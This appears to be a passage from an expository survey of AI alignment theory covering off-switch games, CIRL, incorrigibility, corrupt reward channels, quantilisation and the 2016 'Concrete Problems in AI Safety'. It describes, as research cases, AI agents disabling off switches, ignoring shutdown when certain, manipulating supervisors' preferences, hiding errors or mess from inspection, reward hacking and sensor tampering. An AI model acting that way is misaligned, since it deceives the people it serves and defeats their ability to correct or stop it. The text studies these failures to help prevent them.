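A robot that wrongly assumes its supervisor's preferences are fixed will respond slowly when they change. Suppose she has asked for filing 20 times, and the robot assumes she asks for the wrong thing one time in ten. Each request multiplies the robot's odds that she wants filing by nine. If she starts to prefer clutter, the robot will treat her first few requests for it as slips, and she will have to ask 20 times to cancel the earlier requests.

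The designers could instead let $\theta$ change and score each outcome by her preferences at the time. The robot could then raise its score by changing her preferences, as the last column of the table shows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell listed this as an open problem for his own approach. Designers need to ensure that a machine has no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. They must also decide how a machine should act for someone whose preferences change over time.

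An online post, *optimisation in manipulating humans engineered fanatics vs yes men*, points out that the direction of such manipulation can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. An agent that maximises whichever goal people agree to has an incentive to get them to agree to the goal on which it can score highest. If it can score 10 when the supervisor agrees to filing and 30 when she agrees to clutter, it will argue for clutter. Dividing every clutter score by ten does not change how cluttered offices rank against each other, but the agent will now argue for filing. The post suggests that an honest learning process is one in which people's final values do not depend sensitively on the agent's initial values.

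### When people do not know what they want

People often have to try something before they know whether they like it. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan the example of someone from a society without tea or coffee. A robot that watched her choose her first drink and then served it every morning would be treating a guess as a preference. He and his colleagues studied a version of the game in which the human discovers her preferences by trying the options, and the robot can help her explore before either knows what she likes.

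By helping her explore, the robot influences what she learns. If the robot never offers her tea, she will not discover that she prefers it. As long as $\theta$ is fixed, the robot gains nothing by steering her towards a drink she likes less, but what it offers still affects the preferences she later expresses.

A person who is unsure what she wants will also make more mistakes with the off switch. If the supervisor makes the right decision about the papers with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6q-8(1-q)$. That is 4.6 if she is right nine times in ten and 1.8 if seven times in ten. If $q$ is below about 57 per cent, waiting is worth less than 0, so the robot does better by switching itself off.

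Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Their own model of human error makes mistakes more likely when less is at stake. The human allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that she makes more mistakes.

They also noted that the robot in their game has no other way to find out what the human wants. If it had one, it might disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself. Suppose the office robot could search the supervisor's emails and learn for certain whether she needs the papers, but doing so reduced the payoff by 1. That plan would be worth 6 − 1 = 5. If she never made mistakes, waiting for her would be worth 6, so the robot would still wait. If she were right only nine times in ten, it would disable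 the switch and read her emails.

### When each of them sees only part of the world

A person may know exactly what she wants but not what an action will do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied this problem, assuming that the human is perfectly rational, that the human and the machine share the same payoff, and that asking questions carries no penalty.

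In their main example, an assistant has some code for deleting a person's files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code was written for the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
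| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code loses 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it gains 2 on average. The expected payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which she then allows only on version 2.0. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. The best plan for both of them therefore requires the assistant to run the code without asking her half the time.

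Giving her more information does not always solve this. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if she can see only the first digit, the assistant always asks her before running the code. If she can see the full number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one of the two types of code without asking. The payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer of the decisions. Letting the assistant send her a limited number of messages can have the same effect. But if it can tell her everything it has observed, there is always a best plan in which it leaves every decision to her.

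Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, came closer to the problem of manipulation by asking whether an assistant that shared a person's goals would ever interfere with what she sees. In some of their examples, the shared reward gives the assistant a reason to be open. Suppose an assistant installs software on a machine with its log turned off, and the installation fails half the time. Running an experiment gains 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it does not. With the log off, the person does best not to run the experiment, which yields 0. With the log on, she can run it only when the installation has succeeded, for an average gain of 0.5. The assistant therefore turns on the log, even though it may expose its own failure.

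In other cases, the assistant does better by hiding information. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of versions of CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which versions will work with her other software, but it can communicate only by removing entries from the list. Its best plan is to remove the incompatible versions. If she knows it does this, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The assistant would not need to remove anything if it could send her messages freely.

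An assistant may also mislead someone to find out what she wants. Emmons and colleagues describe a person who cares a great deal whether her computing jobs run on ordinary processors or graphics chips, and a little about the brand. Both machines available today use ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. The assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, watches which she picks, and uses what it learns when it later chooses for her. The researchers call this interference instead of deception, because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. But a person who believed the display would be deceived about the machine.

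They found that human error creates a third incentive. Suppose one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. In their model, the person makes more mistakes when the difference in value looks small. With $\beta$ equal to 1, she chooses correctly 73 per cent of the time if she knows the difference is 1, and 99.9 per cent of the time if she knows it is 7. If she reads only the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98 per cent of the time. Her expected payoff is about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the assistant withholds the manual.

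A fixed $\theta$ prevents the assistant from gaining by changing what counts as success, but these examples show that it can still gain by changing what the person sees and does. She benefits in the examples because the assistant knows enough about her interests. An assistant that was mistaken about them could harm her with the same methods.

### When behaviour is a poor guide

The robot learns about $\theta$ from what the human does, so it needs a model of how preferences lead to actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that a single action can leave the robot uncertain even if it assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Suppose a supervisor who wants order would always file papers, while one who wants to keep busy would be equally likely to file or sweep. If the robot initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its supervisor wants order, seeing her file should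 raise that to 67 per cent. If both kinds of supervisor would always file, seeing her file should not change its belief.

A supervisor could help the robot by choosing an action that reveals more about her preferences, as in the paperclip game. For example, if she wanted to keep busy, she could always sweep. But this works only if the robot interprets her choice as she intends. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a person steering a robot through a maze could use left and right turns to spell out her preferences in binary code. She could communicate as much as she liked this way, but if the robot used the wrong code, it might do the opposite of what she wanted. Learning by imitation gives the robot less information but is less fragile.

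Behaviour may also fail to show whether a person values what she does. Hadfield-Menell described a pattern of brain activity that reliably predicts someone's next action. The pattern could reflect her looking forward to ice cream, or it could trigger a tic she would like to be rid of. To tell the two apart, the robot needs an assumption about values that it cannot learn by observing her. If that assumption makes it systematically misread her actions, more observation may only make it more confident in the wrong $\theta$.

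The correct $\theta$ may also be missing from the possibilities the robot considers. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues tested this in a repeated game in which a human tells a robot which of ten actions to take and the robot decides whether to obey. When they gave the robot irrelevant features, it eventually learned to ignore them. When they left out features that mattered to the human, the robot could become confident in the wrong answer, and sometimes disobeyed in the first round.

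### When the robot stops deferring

The office robot waits for its supervisor because it is unsure what she wants, so it has less reason to wait as it learns. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that she would be glad to lose the papers.

| Probability that she would be glad | Act at once | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
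| 90% | 7 | 9 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.395 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will bypass her once it is sure enough of what she wants. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

MIRI called a version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine that is supposed to serve human preferences has learned everything it expects to learn from people, their objections give it no reason to stop. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) gives the example of such a machine planning to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour.

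When Filan raised this problem, Hadfield-Menell replied that a robot that had truly learned a person's preferences would not need an off switch. This is reasonable if the robot is right, since overruling her would then prevent a mistake. He also pointed out that if preferences can drift, the robot may always have more to learn. But that reply gives up the assumption that $\theta$ is fixed, and it was this assumption that removed the robot's incentive to change her preferences.

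The more serious danger is a robot that is certain and wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth $2-52\theta$, or either 2 or −50. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever it believes about $\theta$ and whatever the human tells it. There is a 5 per cent chance that the sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1, and the loss of 50 in that case lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in the other cases, so her expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

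An off switch does not help if the robot can ignore it. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it never considers that the sign might be wrong, so a command to stop gives it no reason to doubt its formula. If the designers force it to obey the switch, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which stops a faulty robot before it does any harm. Her expected payoff is then 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the switch works, it will, and she again expects to lose.

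Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module whose code people can check separately, and that the robot should have a slight incentive to keep the module working even if the rest of its program contains serious errors. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

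## What an agent can learn when its reward signal may be corrupt

A robot that learns from watching a person will draw the wrong conclusions if its camera records her actions incorrectly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt and colleagues asked what any agent can learn when the information about its goal may be wrong. They treated software bugs, sensor faults, hijacked channels and deceived supervisors as forms of one problem, which they called reward corruption.

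Their first example is a real agent, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, that was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The designers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent circled in a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and scored about 20 per cent more than a boat that won. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a simplified version of the race on a grid. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares to keep collecting the same reward.

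The other main example is imaginary. A house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

### True and observed reward

The model is a corrupt reward Markov decision process, or CRMDP. Each state $s$ of the world has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which reflects what the designers want. A corruption function $C_s$, much like the delusion function in value reinforcement learning, turns it into the reward the agent observes:

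$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In the shower, $C_s$ turns every reward into 1. Everitt and Hutter's agent could predict how each kind of tampering would affect its reward, but an agent in a CRMDP does not know which states are corrupt. Nor can it find out by measuring the reward repeatedly, which would help with random noise, because it observes a 1 every time it is in the shower.

Everitt and colleagues measured failure by regret, the true reward an agent loses by not knowing which environment it is in. If $\dot G_t(\mu,\pi)$ is the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$ over $t$ steps, its regret is

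$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi')-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi).$$

Its worst-case regret is the largest value this takes in any environment the agent might face.

### Every environment has a twin

Suppose the house robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0.8. The obvious explanation is that the shower has broken the sensor, but the sensor might be broken in the kitchen, and the robot's owner might really want it to stand in the shower.

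| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower is corrupt | True reward in the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bake cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The twin reverses every true reward, replacing $\dot R$ with $1-\dot R$, and changes the corruption function so that the observations stay the same. The robot must therefore behave the same way in both environments. If it spends a share $x$ of its time in the shower, its regret per step is $0.8x$ in the first environment and $0.8(1-x)$ in the twin. These add up to 0.8 whatever $x$ is, so at least one of them must be 0.4 or more.

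The general proof works the same way. The true rewards in an environment $\mu$ and its twin $\mu^-$ add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. If $M_\mu$ and $m_\mu$ are the highest and lowest totals any policy can get in $\mu$, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu,\pi)+\mathrm{Reg}_t(\mu^-,\pi)=M_\mu-m_\mu.$$

At least one of the two regrets is at least half of the right-hand side. Applying this to the environment with the widest gap between $M_\mu$ and $m_\mu$ gives the no-free-lunch theorem: if the true rewards and the corruption could be anything, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum possible.

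Everitt and colleagues did not find this surprising. Allowing every kind of corruption removes any connection between what the agent observes and what its designers want. The theorem is useful because it shows that designers must assume something about when the signal is reliable, and that a better learning algorithm cannot replace that assumption.

### Treating reward as evidence

One reasonable assumption is that only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues supposed that at most $q$ of the risky states were corrupt and that the designers had made all other states safe. They also assumed an easy task, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, and at least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 0.5.

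They then compared two Bayesian agents. One maximises the reward it expects to observe, while the other, like a value learner, maximises the true reward it expects and uses the observed reward only as evidence. Both can still have almost the greatest possible regret. With $n$ risky states, of which two may be corrupt, their worst-case regret per step approaches $1-1/n$.

For example, suppose the robot visits ten rooms and observes rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It can't check whether any of them are correct, so it settles in the room it believes is best, probably the one where it observed 1. But it would have observed the same rewards if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room where it observed 0.1 were really worth 1. The observed reward would then be corrupt in only two rooms, but the robot would get 0.9 less than it could at every step for ever.

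This is a worst case. An agent with accurate beliefs about corruption would do well on average, but designers cannot be sure they have given it such beliefs. Corrupt states with high observed rewards are especially dangerous because the agent seeks out high rewards. The robot in this example can settle in a corrupt room by mistake, even though it is not trying to deceive itself.

### Checking a state from somewhere else

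In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot can learn how good it is to stand in the shower only from the reward it receives while standing there. If that reward is corrupt, the robot has no other evidence to correct it. Everitt and colleagues proposed decoupled feedback, which gives the agent information about states other than the one it is in. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

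Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Those could be the true rewards, but if one observation is wrong, the true rewards are both 0 or both 1. In each state, an agent with decoupled feedback observes rewards for both states. If it observes 0 for the first and 1 for the second in both states, those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

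In general, the agent can learn every true reward if it can get a report on each state from at least one place known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ places. At most $q$ reports can be wrong, so in the second case the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, the average regret of an agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero. The proof does not show that this happens quickly. Its agent explores at random, and for a grid of 25 squares with five possible actions, the formula allows about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps of exploration.

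They used this condition to rank four ways of learning values:

| Method | Where the agent can learn about a state | Can it overcome faulty sensors? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | No, if any state may be corrupt |
| CIRL | Mostly in nearby states, by watching what the human does | Not always |
| Learning from stories | Wherever it can hear or read a story | Yes, by comparing many reports |
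| Semi-supervised learning | In a safe place such as the laboratory, where a person carefully evaluates situations | Yes, by relying on the safe place |

*CIRL Wireheading*, an online post, argued that if a reinforcement learner can subvert its sensory data, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) agent can too. Others replied that a CIRL agent treats the data as evidence about a hidden reward and so has no incentive to corrupt it.

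Everitt and colleagues answered with an example that can be restated as an office with two rooms. Whenever the robot is in the back room and lets the supervisor decide where they go, it sees her choose to stay, yet half the time they end up in the front room. She may like the back room and often fail to stay there, or she may be trying to reach the front room and succeeding half the time, while the robot's camera misreports her choice. In the front room, her choices have no effect on where they go, so the robot learns nothing by watching her there. If it considers a working camera more likely, it will stay in the back room forever, even if she wanted the front one. The defenders of CIRL were right that the robot has no incentive to break its camera, but a broken camera can still keep it in the wrong room. The example needs a more elaborate set-up than the shower, and Everitt and colleagues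 allowed that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than reinforcement learners.

The ranking applies only to faults that depend on where the agent is. If the storytellers share a prejudice, the robot will hear it wherever it goes, and a majority vote won't correct it. Everitt and colleagues therefore thought it safest to combine sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

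### Tests of decoupled feedback

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, their agent takes one action and asks for approval of another, drawn independently from the same policy. Suppose the office robot can press a button that adds 100 to its next score. If the supervisor scores the action the robot has just taken, the robot will learn that pressing the button is worth 100. If she scores a separately drawn action instead, a score for filing is as likely to include the extra 100 as a score for pressing the button, so on average the extra 100 doesn't change which action looks better.

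They tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and received feedback through the distance between two movable blocks. An ordinary reinforcement learner moved the blocks to inflate its feedback in 78 per cent of episodes and collected an average true reward of 1.0. The best decoupled agent disturbed the feedback in 6 per cent of episodes and collected an average of 13.7. An agent whose rewards could not be corrupted disturbed it just as often, which suggests that the decoupled agent's disturbances were mostly accidents.

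Decoupling accounted for only part of the improvement. A similar agent that asked for approval of the action it had just taken had a rate of 18 per cent, because approval already covers long-term consequences and the agent had no reason to plan for future tampering. The approval also came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a person. The theory assumes that tampering raises the score of every action equally. This assumption fails for what Uesato and colleagues called self-aggrandising actions, which raise the score only when the supervisor is asked about those actions, such as persuading her that persuasion is good.

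Even reliable information from outside the reward signal helps only if the agent uses it well. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, gave language models a game in which one of two buttons paid a point and a scorekeeper reported the results. When the reports reversed, either the buttons had swapped or the scorekeeper had begun to lie, and the models could not tell which from the reports alone. They then saw one independently verified result, which was enough to distinguish the two cases. A model with 72 billion parameters caught every lying scorekeeper, but misclassified an honest one as lying 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 per cent when the buttons had swapped. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason in writing first, so they might do better if allowed to.

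### Choosing at random among good options

If the agent has no other source to check a reward against, it can at least avoid simply choosing the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues borrowed quantilisation from Jessica Taylor. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there.

If good states are as common as the earlier assumption requires, at least a share $1-\delta$ of all states will be on the list. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, so with $|\mathcal S|$ states in total, the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

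$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|\mathcal S|}\right).$$

A higher $\delta$ leaves better states on the list but shortens it, so corrupt states make up a larger share. The best compromise is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}$, which limits regret to $1-(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|})^2$. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this limit is about 0.06. With two corrupt rooms out of ten it is about 0.69, still lower than the Bayesian agents' 0.9.

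Randomness helps because a maximiser would seek out the corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues suggested that an agent in the boat race could give up about 20 per cent of the highest score and choose at random among many winning routes. But the agent must randomise over states rather than actions. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the shower, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up there.

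The assumption that corrupt states are rare fits a robot whose reward sensor fails in the shower better than one that can tamper with the sensor itself. If a robot can lock its sensor at the maximum and then go anywhere, every room has a corrupt version, so half of all states are corrupt. The formula then guarantees a true reward of only about 0.09.

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 squares. One corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid had one, two or four goal squares, each with a reward of 0.9, and empty squares had a reward of 0.1. Each agent ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward.

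| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning, which favours better-looking actions but often tries others | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

Q-learning observed an average reward of about 0.92 in all three versions because it spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The quantilising agents did much better with two or four goals, but their results varied widely between runs because each run depended on which square the agent picked. In theory, the recommended $\delta$ for this grid is 0.8, which would guarantee 0.64 if good states were common. The agent got 0.049 with a single goal because good states are not common in that version.

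Designers of current systems use a related method when a model generates many candidate answers or actions and a scoring program picks one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the more candidates there are, the more likely the top score is to be an overestimate. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates reduces this risk.

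A different assumption allows an agent to detect corruption from its own rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that true reward changes gradually between similar states, so a sudden jump is suspicious. On two small grids, an ordinary learner headed for the corrupt squares and earned a true reward of 48. An agent that ignored suspicious squares earned 64, as much as one that saw the true rewards, though it needed about twice as many episodes. The designers must specify in advance which states count as similar. The method might also miss gradual corruption, such as a robot changing its supervisor's mind a little each day.

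### What the single model leaves out

The theorems do not depend on how a reward became corrupt, so the same test applies to a loose wire and to a robot that deceives its supervisor. The test is whether the agent can get a report from a source the fault does not affect. This helps designers, who cannot list every possible fault. But the model represents a deceived supervisor only as a state with the wrong reward attached, so it omits what she saw and believed.

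*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes those beliefs in its mathematical model. In the paper's example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes the absence of errors as a good sign, training on her ratings teaches the assistant to hide them. It may also teach an assistant to waste effort on making good work look good. A corruption function could reproduce her mistaken ratings, but the paper's model also represents how she arrived at them. If the designers know how she interprets what she sees, they can sometimes infer what she wants from her ratings.

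The model also does not record whether the agent caused the corruption. The racing boat found a flaw that its designers had left in the scoring, while a robot that hijacks its reward channel creates the flaw itself, but in a CRMDP both are visits to a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues left open the case where the agent can influence the corruption function, and gave the delusion box as an example. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) later separated the two cases. It used "reward tampering" only for an agent's improper influence on the process that produces its reward, including the feedback that trains that process. Designers can repair a flaw in the scoring once they find it, but an agent with a reason to tamper may look for another.

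The true reward $\dot R$ is also fixed. If the robot persuades its supervisor to like clutter, her new opinion must count as an error about her own values in this model. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) instead let the person's reward function change. In their example, Bob does not want an AI to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he will come to want them. No policy is best by both sets of values. They point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem welcome, so one cannot tell from the equations alone which of Bob's opinions is corrupt.

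Decoupled feedback does not solve the problem of a robot that changes its supervisor's mind. Once her mind has been changed, she will give the cluttered office a ten whether she rates it from her desk, the kitchen or the laboratory.

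## How the problem entered mainstream machine learning in 2016

Until June 2016, the arguments about rewards and value learning had circulated mainly among specialists. That month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented some of them to machine learning researchers at large. Its six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, by which they meant unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of a real system.

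Public discussion of such accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could be discussed without these cases, and that relying on them could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Dario Amodei gave a fuller explanation that August, recorded in *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). He had found the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, and believed their scenarios were what the same problems would look like in a far more powerful system. He disagreed with them about tactics, because he wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems, so that each result would guide the next attempt.

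The five problems are preventing harmful side effects, preventing reward hacking, supervising a system when people can check only a little of its work, letting it explore safely while it learns, and keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those it was trained in. An office-cleaning robot illustrates all five.

### Six sources of reward hacking

Reward hacking means finding an easy solution that scores well on the designer's formal objective but defeats its purpose. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, treated the term as another name for wireheading. Amodei and colleagues used it more broadly. They listed six sources of reward hacking, and wireheading falls under only the last.

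| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The agent can check its goal only through imperfect senses | A robot that gets reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
| Complicated systems | More code leaves more faults to exploit | An agent could in principle run code of its own from inside a Super Mario game |
| Abstract rewards | A learned scoring model rates some inputs far too highly | An agent finds an input that fools a neural network |
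| Goodhart's law | A measure stops tracking the goal once an agent optimises it | A robot that gets reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| Feedback loops | Part of the objective reinforces itself | A program shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular |
| Environmental embedding | Something physical computes the reward, and the agent can reach it | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

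Environmental embedding is the earlier argument about the reward channel. Amodei and colleagues were especially concerned about cases where a person helps produce the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. They thought this kind of hacking would be particularly difficult to avoid.

Deceiving a supervisor fits better under partially observed goals, since she also sees only part of the office. One of the paper's examples is a robot that hides when people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. It resembles Armstrong's agent, which avoids its programmer because the answer might be inconvenient. Changing what the supervisor wants does not fit neatly anywhere in the list. The closest case is the advertising program, which uses people's clicks to decide which advertisements are useful but also influences those clicks through its choice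 of type size.

Dewey's main idea also appears, without his name, in the discussion of partially observed goals. Amodei and colleagues noted that some reward function over actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but that it often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it in practice. Dewey had relied on a function of this kind to make his agent ignore a photograph taped over its camera.

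*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* cites much of the early theory among its 170 references, including Ring and Orseau's paper on the delusion box, Dewey's 2011 paper and a later one, Hibbard's paper on model-based utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter's work on value reinforcement learning. Its acknowledgements also include Dewey and Orseau. It does not cite Hutter's 2005 book, Hibbard's 2001 proposal, his 2012 paper warning that a machine would change people's values, or Soares's *The Value Learning Problem*. It cites Armstrong's papers on motivated value selection and utility indifference only in a group citation near the end, as work by a "futurist community" on how future systems might learn human preferences.

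### Remedies and their weaknesses

Amodei and colleagues suggested ten remedies, which they described as preliminary, and several concern teachers. One was to train the reward function in advance, from examples or demonstrations, and then keep it unchanged. The robot could not threaten or persuade a fixed reward function, though hiding the mess could still fool it. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the function couldn't learn anything after training, which might create other weaknesses. Hibbard met the same difficulty when he fixed people's values at the moment his agent started to act.

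Another remedy is to make the agent indifferent to certain variables, so that it seeks reward without trying to alter the reward function or manipulate people. Armstrong's correction was an early attempt at this, but the passage does not cite it. The difficulty is choosing the right variables. A robot that is indifferent to the number its supervisor types may still try to change the opinion that number is based on.

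Designers could also blind the agent by training it so that its internal workings carry no information about how its reward arises. Amodei and colleagues gave no weakness for this approach, but when the reward comes from a person, blinding would also remove knowledge the agent needs. An office robot has to understand its supervisor to ask her sensible questions, and much of that knowledge would also help it influence her scores.

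Combining several rewards makes each of them less worth hacking. Suppose the supervisor, a camera and a colleague who looks in the cupboard each score the office out of ten. If the robot hides the mess in the cupboard, it gets 9, 9 and 0. Both the average of 6 and the minimum of 0 are below the 8.0 that it expected from cleaning in the original example. But one action may corrupt all the rewards together. If the robot also locks the cupboard, the colleague sees no mess either, and all three scores are 9.

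A tripwire is a weakness that designers deliberately leave in a system and monitor, such as an unlocked terminal where a robot could type its own score. If the robot exploits the weakness, the designers stop it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and do something less obvious instead. Tripwires are therefore most useful against agents that understand little about the people watching them.

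They also suggested rewarding an agent for the future it plans instead of its current state. Designers can no longer penalise an agent once it has replaced its reward function, but they can penalise it for planning to. Similarly, someone who would enjoy a drug once addicted may not want to become an addict. This idea came partly from Hibbard. To protect a teacher with it, designers would need a model that predicts when a plan will change her mind, and a rule for which changes to penalise.

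### Why limited attention invites deception

The supervision problem, which Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight, arises because people have limited time to evaluate a robot's work. The robot's real objective might be how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Designers therefore use quicker signals, such as whether the user looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can improve these signals by hiding the dirt.

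In the original example, the robot's better plan depends on which of the supervisor's scores count. Cleaning is worth 8 to the robot. If every score counts and she opens the cupboard with probability $p$, hiding the mess is worth $9(1-p)$, so cleaning is better only if she opens it more than one evening in nine. If the robot learns only from evenings on which she inspects everything, hiding earns 0 and cleaning earns 8, so cleaning is better however rarely she inspects.

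This arrangement is a simple form of what Amodei and colleagues called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only occasionally but must do well all the time. An agent that ignored the other evenings would learn very slowly, so they wanted it to work out which easy-to-get signals predict the real reward, and when. A cleaning robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" is a good substitute for a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt is easier still. It would then have a reason to be open with the user, because hiding a mess under the rug would make her reaction a less reliable guide to the reward it is trying to maximize.

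The argument works only if the robot can't tell which evenings she will inspect. Otherwise, it could learn to clean on those evenings and hide the mess on the rest. The inspection also has to be reliable. If the robot has already persuaded her that clutter is creative, she will sincerely give the mess a ten even after examining it carefully for a few hours.

### What the new approach gained and lost

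*Concrete Problems* reached readers whom the earlier theorists had not. In the August interview, Amodei told Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute that even Oren Etzioni, a vocal critic of worries about long-term AI risk, had praised it. Olah (2016) introduced it on Google's research blog, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, as an alternative to earlier, mostly hypothetical discussion. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended the paper as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund, though four of the paper's authors were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy.

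Amodei and colleagues also proposed experiments with more realistic delusion boxes, such as a physics simulation where an agent could distort its own view by altering the light around it. They suggested an Atari game in which the agent could change the score on the screen without changing the real score. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already part of OpenAI Gym, a collection of training environments.

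But Amodei and colleagues said almost nothing about a learner that changes its teacher. They mentioned coercing or harming people in one sentence and manipulating them in another, and otherwise mostly took the designer's intention as given. They discussed CIRL mainly as a way to avoid side effects. This was a reasonable choice in 2016, when a typical reinforcement learning agent played video games and had nobody to persuade. As a result, though, the experiments that followed included no teacher whom an agent could influence.

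### Small worlds with a hidden score

*Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017) credited *Concrete Problems* with a shift towards empirical testing. It introduced nine small test worlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) described in full. Each is a grid of at most ten squares by ten. The agent receives an ordinary reward, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers want.

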